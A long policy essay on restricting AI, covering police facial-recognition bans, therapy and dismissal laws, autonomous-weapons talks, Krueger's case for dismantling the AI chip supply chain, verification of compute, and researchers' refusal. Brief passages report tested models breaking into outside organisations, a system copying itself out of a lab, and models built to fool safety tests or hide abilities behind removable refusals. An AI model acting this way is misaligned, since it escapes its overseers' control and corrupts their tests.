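Facial recognition software compares a face in surveillance footage with a database of photographs, such as mugshots, and returns possible matches. When a match is wrong, the police may arrest the wrong person. Morales and Gutierrez (2026), in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, describe two such arrests in Detroit. Robert Williams spent 30 hours in jail, and police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, while she was getting her daughters ready for school. Amanda Merkwae of the American Civil Liberties Union told them that almost all known false matches that led to wrongful arrests were of Black people.

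In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition, and more cities followed. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business. Amazon barred police from using its software for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to American police departments until there was a national law. But police use continued, because departments could buy from other suppliers, such as Clearview AI.

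Some legal bans have not lasted either. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. California's partial three-year moratorium expired in January 2023, and one of its sponsors then proposed a law that would permit some police use, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. That year the assembly of Anchorage, Alaska, voted 10–1 to ban city agencies from using the technology, except in investigations involving several police agencies.

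That exception matters because a police department can use facial recognition without owning the software. In February 2026 Milwaukee's police told a public meeting that they had been sending pictures to other agencies, which ran the searches for them. They had no written procedure. Jannene (2026) reports in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* that members of the commission that oversees the police hadn't known the practice was continuing. One member cited the cost of mistakes, including a $300,000 settlement in Detroit.

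The next day Milwaukee's police chief banned the department from using facial recognition. The police union objected that the software only generates leads, which officers must investigate before arresting anyone, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. The Detroit arrests suggest that officers don't always investigate enough. The ban is only the chief's directive, so a later chief could presumably withdraw it without a vote.

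The Milwaukee case also shows that a breach at the point of use can be hard to detect, because a suspect may not know that software picked him out, and a department that has someone else run a search has no contract for the city council to find. Even so, in October 2026 Bloomington, Indiana, and Tempe, Arizona, voted to ban another police technology, cameras that read licence plates. Tempe's ordinance includes dismissal and possible criminal penalties for city employees who break it, according to FOX 10's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban automated license plate reader cameras* (2026). Bloomington's ban still lets the state police and the university's police use their own cameras, according to WFIU News' *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026).

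### Therapy and dismissal

American states have also restricted AI in work they expect a person to do. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients in their place. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material. In 2026 California adopted AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

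These laws work best against a company that advertises an AI therapist. They work less well when someone describes their depression to a general-purpose chatbot, because the company can say it doesn't offer therapy. The state would then have to show that the conversation was therapy anyway, or pass a separate, broader law about what chatbots may say to distressed people.

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, restricts employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system for one of these decisions, a person must first corroborate the decision, for example from personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate it, the employer may not use the system's output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing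 that it relied primarily on the system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

Workers had reason to want such a law. Some Meta employees complained that people who had taken medical leave were disproportionately selected for layoffs by the company's AI tools, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. In an OECD survey cited by ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90 percent of American managers said their firms used at least one automated management tool.

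But the duties depend heavily on the word "primarily". An employer who says that the software was one consideration among several may not have to provide a human check or notify the worker, and without a notice the worker has little reason to suspect anything. The state's labor commissioner, the attorney general or a local prosecutor could investigate, but someone would have to alert them.

The law is also narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and other decisions and required employers to give notice before using a system. Newsom objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*. Giving notice would have been a burden, but workers would have known where to look for a breach.

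### Autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, so any limit on AI weapons has to come from elsewhere. Countries have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks began before Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

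An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. It matches sensor data to a description of what to attack, so whoever activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, so an army using them must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

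Countries at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 did not agree to negotiate such a treaty. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

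Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision, because it works by consensus. In the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 163 states had voted in October for negotiating an instrument. The previous review conference, in 2021, also sent the question back to experts after Russia and the United States resisted binding rules. Campaigners then suggested that willing states make their own treaty and press the others to join, an approach that had largely worked for anti-personnel mines, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

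A separate treaty would avoid the veto, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build these weapons. Compliance would also be difficult to check. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how much a human took part in an attack. The same drone could fly one day with a person approving each strike and the next day without one, and an observer on the ground would see no difference.

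### One model, many uses

Better drafting and more inspectors could fix many of the problems described so far, but a limit on use would still not be a limit on development. A developer trains a general-purpose model once and then sells it for thousands of purposes. If a law forbids one of them, the developer loses some revenue but can continue its training and research as before.

An example with invented numbers shows how small the effect can be. A developer expects to spend $2 billion on training and running a model and to earn $5 billion in revenue. Programmers account for $3 billion of that, medicine for $500 million, hiring for $250 million, and everything else for the rest. A law then bars the model from medicine and hiring. Revenue falls by 15 percent, to $4.25 billion, which still leaves a profit of $2.25 billion. To make the model unprofitable, legislators would have to bar uses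 that bring in more than $3 billion, which is more than all the revenue from programmers.

The lost revenue could still lead the developer to spend less on its next model. If it cut the training budget by the same 15 percent, better algorithms would make up for the cut in less than two months at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume.

The model would hardly be different either. It learned about medicine and coding from the same huge collection of text, and it can still answer a programmer who asks about chest pain. A law could require the developer to train the model to refuse such questions. The preamble to the EU's ban on intimate images mentions cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse. So a limit on use can change how a developer trains a model, but it doesn't make the model smaller or less capable at anything else. If the model is open-weight,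 users can often remove the refusals.

For someone who fears losing control of AI, this law also restricts the wrong uses. It does not restrict coding, the skill that AI companies use to build the next model. It also would not affect a company that used its model only internally. The AI Act does not apply to systems that developers make and use solely for scientific research, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

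Legislators could try to limit the dangerous use directly by forbidding companies to use AI for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for such work is a brief, voluntary version of this. A binding rule might slow development considerably, but it would lack the main advantage of other limits on use, which is that the people affected, such as patients or job applicants, can notice a breach. A breach of this rule would take place on the company's own computers, so regulators would need inspectors inside the company or employees willing to report it.

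### Permitting only narrow AI

Governments could also limit the kinds of AI that companies may build. In his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, argues that they should close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. Companies could still build many other kinds, as long as AI "remains a human tool" (chapter *Engineering the future*). A program that predicts the shapes of proteins would stay legal even if it did this far better than any scientist, because it can't run a company or write software.

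The proposal is attractive because it would keep much of what people want from AI, including new medicines, and because it would apply to the labs that develop AI, unlike rules about its use in hospitals or hiring. Its success depends on whether lawmakers can write a law that distinguishes narrow systems from general ones.

EU law already distinguishes general-purpose AI models from narrower ones. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with as many operations that only transcribes speech does not count. But the developer of a general-purpose model in the EU only has to produce documents and a copyright policy. If the law banned these models instead, developers would have billions of dollars at stake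 in the definition and would look for ways around it.

Legislators could define a narrow system by its declared purpose, but the developer chooses what to declare. A better method would be to test the system, for example by checking whether a medical model fails at legal and programming problems. However, a developer can train a general model to refuse everything outside medicine. The model would then fail those problems while keeping its underlying abilities, and a little more training could remove the refusals. Legislators could instead restrict the training data, which is harder to disguise. A model trained only on protein sequences can't draft a contract. But this restriction would exclude many useful tools, such as medical assistants, which need to understand ordinary language and learn it from very broad text.

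Aguirre's version avoids part of this difficulty because it forbids only systems that combine all three properties. A general chatbot that does nothing until someone asks it a question could remain legal. However, autonomy often depends on the software around a model as well as on the model. A programmer can connect a chatbot to other programs and have it keep working towards a goal without retraining it. A regulator that approved the chatbot as a tool would have to watch what every customer connected to it.

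Probably for such reasons, the essay also proposes a limit on computation, which is easier to measure. Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100 chips would need over nine months to reach it. The cap would probably account for most of the proposal's practical effect, and it would make the proposal a full ban with a high threshold. Like the thresholds in the treaty and the Act, the cap would weaken as algorithms improved.

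A law can therefore clearly separate a protein model from an agent that can do almost any office job. Most commercial systems lie between these extremes. The law could let an agency decide those cases, but companies would then need the agency's permission, and the result would closely resemble the charters in the Act.

### Which harms these limits can reach

Limits on use are suited to harms that happen when somebody applies AI to a particular person. A court can compare how an employer's software treated men and women. A city can stop its police from scanning faces, and a medical board can punish a clinic that lets a chatbot prescribe the wrong drug. These laws don't require anyone to predict what AI will be able to do in ten years, and legislators can amend them if they work badly.

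Limits on particular sectors and uses can't prevent a developer from losing control of a system before it reaches a customer. While Anthropic was testing its models, they broke into outside organisations, and no rule about hospitals, employers or police would have applied. Nor would such rules cover a system that copied itself out of a laboratory during training, because it would not belong to any sector.

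Some people think the harms these limits can address matter most. In 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the open letter that asked for a pause. They argued that regulators should deal with harm companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers and spreading synthetic media, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from it. The wrongful arrests in Detroit support the first part of their argument because they are documented, while experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of a future system. A ban on new frontier models would also not have protected Robert Williams, because the software that misidentified him already existed.

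The reply is that an uncertain harm can still deserve more attention if it is large enough. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a million can reasonably treat it as a distraction from false arrests. That view is much harder to defend at 5 percent, the lower end of the survey result that Grace cites. But a 5 percent risk of extinction would not make false arrests acceptable, and a legislature can pass laws to address both harms.

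Bans on particular uses of AI do compete with other AI rules for lawmakers' time. When the EU was amending the AI Act in early 2026, Finland warned that adding prohibited practices could complicate and delay the other changes, according to comments in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU added two bans anyway, five months later.

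## Is stopping AI easier to enforce than regulating it?

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, a post from the spring of 2026, David Krueger argues that governments could enforce a halt to AI development more easily than rules for developing AI safely. Krueger is a computer scientist and former Cambridge professor who helped to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. People who consider a ban on advanced AI unrealistic often suggest something milder, such as compulsory safety tests, but Krueger thinks they are wrong about which is harder to enforce.

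He asks which policy would more easily bring the risk down to an acceptable level once governments have adopted it, leaving aside whether a halt would be politically easier to get. He uses "stopping" to mean a treaty to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which he had proposed on 2 April in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. This goes well beyond the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would leave existing chips running under inspection.

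### The argument

Krueger thinks a very powerful AI could give one country or company control of the future. If so, a government that suspects its rival of secretly building one has a strong reason to build its own, regardless of its domestic laws. He concludes that the risk can't fall to an acceptable level unless rivals, above all the United States and China, make an agreement that each can verify.

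If the agreement lets some development continue, each side has to know where the other's chips are and what they are computing. That is harder than checking that there are no chips, partly because factories keep producing new ones and a government could divert a few at a time. If an American shipment disappeared, the United States might really have lost it, but China would have to take its word for that.

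The two sides also have to agree on which computations to allow. If they allow only existing models, with no further training, people can still make those models more powerful by giving them better tools and instructions, and can use them to do AI research. Banning some requests might not help, since a user can break a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. If the agreement allows new models that pass safety tests, negotiators have to choose the tests, and no set of tests can yet show that a model won't go rogue. Each government would prefer tests that suit its own models, and developers can build a model to fool a particular test.

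Finally, such an agreement leaves chips and trained models in place, so a government that decides to break it might need only days to get the forbidden system, a delay known as breakout time. If the chip industry were dismantled, Krueger thinks rebuilding it would take years, which would give other countries time to negotiate. He therefore thinks that anyone who considers a halt too hard to enforce should expect other agreements to be even harder.

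### Which risks need an agreement

The first premise is true of some risks but not others. In *Treaties, regulations, and research can be complements*, Manheim (2026) points out that a country can deal with fraud and discrimination through its own laws, and that a treaty on them would be a distraction. He agrees with Krueger that one country's rules can't end a race between great powers. Krueger replied that he doesn't see stopping and regulating AI as opposites. He thinks a halt is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI much, because countries could then choose their own rules without worrying about falling behind.

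Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States could control frontier AI, including the most dangerous systems, through domestic law, at least for a while, if it kept its lead through export controls and protected its models from theft. That period would probably be short, because the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind.

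### Finding the chips

Any agreement about hardware, including Krueger's, begins with finding the chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart review methods for finding chips and checking what they compute. They assume governments strongly support the agreement, but that some state may spend billions of dollars trying to cheat. The table uses their estimates of when each method could be ready.

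| Method | What it detects or prevents | When it could be ready | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry with inspections** | Chips missing from a declared data centre | Within a year | Data centres that nobody declared |
| **Location checks built into chips** | Chips that have left their declared region | Two to four years | Chips without the feature, or whose secret key someone has copied |
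| **Satellite images** | Large undeclared data centres | Within a year | Small or disguised sites |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Many kinds of secret project | Now; other fields already use them | Small, tightly guarded teams |
| **Re-running declared work** | False records of what chips did | Once both sides have a data centre they trust | Work on chips outside the records |
| **Limits on connections between groups of chips** | Large training runs spread over many chips | Soon, with slightly modified equipment | Training methods that need little communication |
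| **Secure processors beside the chips** | Forbidden computations | About two to three years | Chips without the processor, and hidden flaws in its design |

A registry is the simplest of these. Each country declares its data centres, and inspectors visit to check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. Cameras can watch the chips between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers inspections usable now but labour-intensive. The most thorough audits, in which inspectors arrive at short notice and take some chips apart, aren't feasible yet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a little-used check, which is to ask owners without warning to send back certain chips, since they couldn't do so if they had secretly sold them.

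Location checks would let inspectors verify where a chip is without visiting it. The chip replies to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. A government that extracted the key could put it in another machine, which would reply in the chip's place, and move the real chip elsewhere.

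Undeclared data centres are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also of limited use for finding these sites, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw a lot of power around the clock too.

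Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites above about 10,000 chips if nobody tried to hide them. This number comes from one computer program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. A government trying to hide a site might still conceal 10,000 chips or more, though Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

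Sales records help, since researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest belong to smaller companies that investigators could probably identify, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. People who worked on a secret project might also report it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and suggest tracking the hundreds or thousands of experts that such a project would need. But a smaller site needs fewer people, so fewer could report it.

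A halt doesn't avoid the problem of hidden chips, because governments can't dismantle chips they haven't found. Krueger accepts this but says the problem gets worse if chip factories keep running. That is true, but Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips fairly reliably, because so few factories make them. They consider old hidden chips the hardest part of enforcement, and those are a problem for both kinds of treaty.

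### Checking what the chips are doing

Krueger's second premise is stronger once inspectors have found the chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the realistic speed used earlier, a training run of 10^24 operations, the upper limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, takes about 700,000 chip-hours. Inspectors have to account for at least 90 percent of the month's computing to rule out such a run. Even 95 percent may not be enough, because an operator who hides 5 percent every month can finish the run in two months.

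The operator keeps a record of every job to account for the hours. Inspectors pick some jobs and repeat them in another data centre to see whether they get the same results. Both governments have to trust that data centre not to leak secrets, because it needs the operator's code and perhaps the operator's models. Inspectors could measure power use instead, but an operator might disguise training as ordinary use of a model by running the training 20 percent slower.

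A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly outside the group. A group that size can answer users' questions in text, but the connections between groups would be too slow to train a large model across many of them by the usual methods. The secure processor in the table would be more flexible. It would sit beside an AI chip in a sealed box, monitor the chip's computations, and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the box. Nobody has yet built one that both the United States and China would trust.

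Checking that a chip is switched off is much easier than checking how it is used, because a chip that is off draws no power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this check as the reliable fallback if other methods fail, and the treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to turn off chips that inspectors can't verify. So Krueger is right that inactivity is easier to check than permitted use, but governments can get this advantage without dismantling the chips.

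### Which computations to allow

The main rival to Krueger's proposal is Plan A, the policy recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies keep developing AI under a limit that rises gradually. Data centres publish the size of their training runs and prove that they are running the code they claim to run, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Eventually either country could halt the chips remotely.

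A limit on size partly answers Krueger's third premise, because two governments can agree on a number more easily than on what makes a model safe. The limit doesn't cover research done by models companies have already trained. The governments would also have to change it as methods improve, and they could disagree each time.

Some critics would rather have governments judge safety directly. In a comment on Manheim's post, Ron Bodkin proposes that developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, and face stricter requirements as models become more capable. A commenter on Krueger's post argues that the poor state of safety testing is a good reason to demand a high standard. But a standard that no developer can meet would in effect halt development, and Krueger's objection to unreliable tests still applies to any standard low enough to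 pass.

His own treaty would not require governments to judge models, but they would still have to define which chips are forbidden. A reader asked him whether he wanted to close TSMC, since he seemed to expect the world to go on making phones and laptops. Ordinary devices are a poor substitute for AI chips. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. But many chips fall between a phone's and an H100 in power, including those in powerful gaming computers, and the treaty would have to specify which of them people could keep.

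### Breakout time

Krueger gives rough guesses for how long a government would need to get a dangerous system after abandoning an agreement. It might need days, or even seconds, if it only had to modify a trained model or use it in a forbidden way. Training a new model might take months. If the agreement had dismantled the chip industry, the government would first have to rebuild it, which would probably take years.

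A calculation supports the first two guesses. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 operations. A government with 100,000 H100 chips could reach that cap in about 42 minutes. A new training run would take 29 days for 10^26 operations and more than nine months for 10^27, though a million chips would cut the longer run to 29 days. Preparing the data and fixing mistakes would add to all of these times.

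Early warning matters because other governments need time to respond. Sanctions usually take months to hurt, and a rival government that expects a dangerous system next week may see no choice except sabotage, an attack, or building its own. With several years of warning, it could try diplomacy first.

The same reasoning counts against a halt that keeps the chips. A government that left Scher and colleagues' treaty could expel the inspectors and start training on the chips it still had. Its breakout time would be much closer to Plan A's than to the breakout time in a world without chip factories. So Krueger's fourth premise supports dismantling the hardware, but it gives little support to a ban on large training runs alone.

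Even dismantling gives years of warning only if governments have found nearly all the chips. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips, which would leave about 300,000 hidden. Those would probably be scattered, but a state that had hidden just 10,000 H100s together could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 29 days, or 10^26 in about nine and a half months, without first building a factory. The 98.5 percent estimate is uncertain, since *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team had different intuitions about secret projects.

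Hidden chips may be more valuable under a halt than under Plan A. According to Rodriguez and Cox, a project with smuggled chips can't keep pace if legal companies keep advancing. It might take the lead if everyone else has stopped, but it would have to work alone, without new published research or better models to copy, and it couldn't replace chips that broke. I don't know of any estimate that settles which effect is larger, and Krueger's breakout times don't include either.

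### Chemical weapons and nuclear arsenals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, looks like good evidence for Krueger. It bans its members from having any chemical weapons, so even one shell is a violation, and inspectors don't need to know how many a country may keep. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The treaty has worked less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017. Inspectors also have to visit ordinary chemical plants, because industry uses some of the same substances. A ban on AI chips that still allowed other computers would need similar checks.

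Nuclear treaties show that hostile powers can verify a limit as well as a ban. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, and their inspectors made more than 300 visits to check. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An earlier treaty between Washington and Moscow banned a class of missiles, which made inspection simpler, but it ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile.

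Missiles are easier to limit than AI because inspectors can count them without tracking how they are used. A chip looks the same whether it is answering questions or training a forbidden model, so inspectors would have to know what it is being used for. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, objects that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, which is a general-purpose technology. This objection is a bigger problem for a treaty that limits AI than for one that removes the chips.

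The ban on chemical weapons probably also succeeded because the weapons were of limited use to armies against well-equipped troops. Nuclear powers consider their arsenals essential and have agreed only to limit them. To governments, AI seems closer in value to nuclear weapons than to chemical weapons, so the chemical ban is a poor guide to whether they would give up AI chips.

### What dismantling would cost, and who would agree to it

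Krueger's plan would close the factories that make the most advanced chips. Their suppliers would lose much of their business, including ASML and the German company Zeiss, which makes the lenses for ASML's chipmaking machines. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand over unregistered chips. They might also have to watch former employees to make sure none secretly rebuilt the industry, though Krueger thinks this would require nothing close to mass surveillance. He says consumers would lose little apart from AI, since phones and laptops haven't improved much recently.

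Buying 20.2 million AI chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100 would cost over $600 billion, before any payment for factories or lost business. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. If the four largest American builders spent all of this year's planned $725 billion on data centres, that percentage would add at most about $7 billion. The equipment would take another year or two to get ready, according to *Introducing Plan A*.

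Krueger replies that the benefits of a less restrictive agreement don't matter if nobody can enforce it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks monitoring would fail and that failure might kill everyone, but it won't persuade someone who thinks monitoring would probably work or that the danger is much smaller.

A commenter on Krueger's post thinks the United States and China are much more likely to agree on safety testing than to stop making advanced chips. Krueger considers the United States the main obstacle because it is furthest ahead. He also points out that people often call a pause politically impossible because they think no one could enforce it, so showing how to enforce one would make it more politically feasible. That might help, but many opponents of a halt have other reasons, such as the money they would lose or the hope of winning the race.

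Bodkin proposes building up rules in stages. A state such as California could require safety cases first, other governments could copy it, and an international agreement could follow. Krueger warns that dismantling AI computing capacity becomes less effective with time, as chips spread and people learn to do more with each one. If the world's capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, there would be roughly 11 times as much to dismantle after two years of small steps.

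Some small steps would make a later halt easier, however. If governments registered every new AI chip and the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at its current rate, the register would cover about 91 percent of that capacity after two years, and the rest would be older chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that governments could test such checks while enforcing export controls, which they already have reasons to do.

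Krueger makes a good case that if rival governments had already agreed to give up advanced chips, they would have less to inspect than under Plan A, and more warning if one of them tried to rebuild. But his argument doesn't show why a government that expects to win the race would sign, or why Taiwan would close its most valuable industry. Someone can therefore accept his claims about enforcement and still work for regulation, because they think governments might actually adopt it.

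## Does one researcher's refusal make a difference?

Geoffrey Hinton did some of the research on neural networks that made current AI possible. In May 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google and began to warn the public about the technology. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", which was that if he hadn't done the work, "somebody else would have", according to Silk (2023), in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*

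Hinton was looking back on his career, but a researcher deciding whether to take or keep a job can use the same excuse. It combines a prediction that someone else would do the work about as well with a moral assumption that this makes it acceptable to do the work, and either could be wrong.

### What a replacement changes

When a researcher refuses a job at a company, the direct effect is the difference between the work she would have done and the work her replacement does. Suppose she would have contributed ten units of capabilities work in her first year. The table uses invented numbers to show how much of that work the company would lose.

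| What happens after she refuses | Replacement's work that year | Work the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| **An equally good person starts at once** | 10 | 0 |
| **A slightly weaker person starts at once** | 9 | 1 |
| **The weaker person starts after three months** | 6.75 | 3.25 |
| **The company finds nobody** | 0 | 10 |
| **A keener person starts at once** | 12 | −2 |

The industry can lose more than the company does, because the replacement may leave a job at a rival. Suppose he was doing eight units of work there, and the rival replaces him with a graduate who does six. The original researcher's company drops from ten units to nine and the rival from eight to six, so the two companies together lose three units, though hers loses only one.

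A company can be so short of skilled people that it already hires everyone it considers good enough. If a researcher refuses to work there, whoever seems to replace her would have been hired anyway, so the company loses nearly all the work she would have done. AI companies look somewhat like this, judging by Anthropic's rapid hiring and the signing bonuses that Meta reportedly offered.

A shortage of chips makes one researcher's departure matter less. Researchers share a limited number of chips, so when one leaves, the others can run more experiments. If the company has more good ideas than it has chips to test them, losing even a brilliant researcher may slow it only slightly. AI tools also help colleagues cover for someone who leaves. A specialist is therefore probably hard to replace immediately but much easier to replace within a year or two.

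### George the chemist and the hundred bandits

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case like the one in the last row of the table. George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work. His wife supports the family, and her job makes it hard to look after their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

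If only results matter, George should accept the job, because his family gets an income and the weapons arrive later. Williams doubted this was the right answer, and certainly didn't think it was obvious. He objected to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would have to give up one of his deepest convictions because of what another chemist planned to do.

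Williams thought results mattered. In a companion case, he accepted that a traveller should probably shoot one captive if that was the only way to save 19 others. A researcher who shares his view can refuse to build a dangerous AI even if someone else will build it, but should still care what happens next. The obvious objection is that refusing may keep the researcher's conscience clear while harming other people. If George's refusal brings a new nerve gas into use a year earlier, its victims are harmed just as much even though he had no part in it.

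George's case also differs from most jobs in AI. He would slow the research only because he would work without enthusiasm, and a company is unlikely to keep paying millions of dollars to a researcher who works that way. George also knows who would replace him, which a researcher at an AI company usually has to guess.

Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) addresses the related excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits come upon 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The bandits become uneasy, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that a person's share in a harm counts even when it is too small to notice by itself.

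The same reasoning applies to a large research effort. Suppose 1,000 researchers together bring superintelligence one year closer, an average of about nine hours each. Suppose also that an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. In a population of 8 billion, that would mean 80 million fewer expected deaths, or an average of 80,000 per researcher. If a replacement would do nine-tenths of the work, refusing would still prevent 8,000 expected deaths.

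Nobody has measured that percentage point, and the calculation can also favour taking the job. Bostrom's figure of 60 million deaths a year, divided among 1,000 researchers, comes to 60,000 lives each if superintelligence would end all those deaths. So the arithmetic doesn't settle whether a researcher should refuse, but it shows that having 999 colleagues is a bad reason to think the choice doesn't matter.

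### Refusing without waiting for others

*Stop pushing the bus* (2023), a short essay from an AI safety forum, argues that each researcher can decide alone to stop, without waiting for an agreement. In its analogy, people are paid for every step they push a bus full of children towards a precipice. One of them says he has to keep pushing because otherwise the others will get all the money. But their own children will die too, so the money is no reason to continue. The essay suggests that researchers refuse capabilities work until safety has caught up, and then return to it.

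A reader objected that this argument works only if disaster is certain. He thought that for a researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent and would be easy to replace, stopping might be altruistic but wouldn't be in her own interest.

The earlier numbers support him. If one researcher in 1,000 stops, and nobody replaces her, she lowers her own chance of dying in the catastrophe by one in 100,000. Even if she values her life at $100 million, that is worth only $1,000 to her, or $5,000 if she values four relatives' lives as highly. She might give up hundreds of times as much in pay. So her interests conflict with everyone else's, which the essay denies. But a researcher who cares about strangers can ignore that conflict, because thousands of lives are reason enough to stop whether or not her colleagues do.

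Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, seems to disagree with the essay, but both can be right, because he is describing what AI developers are willing to do and the essay is about what a person should do. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes him as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordination. Gao was explaining why he supported a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, which asked the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research.

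### The resignations of 2026

A researcher who quits can warn the public, and that warning remains public even if a replacement takes over the experiments. People outside a company rarely know what its staff think, and they have more reason to believe a warning from someone who gave up money to make it. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) counts 12 public departures over such concerns up to September 2026, starting with the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

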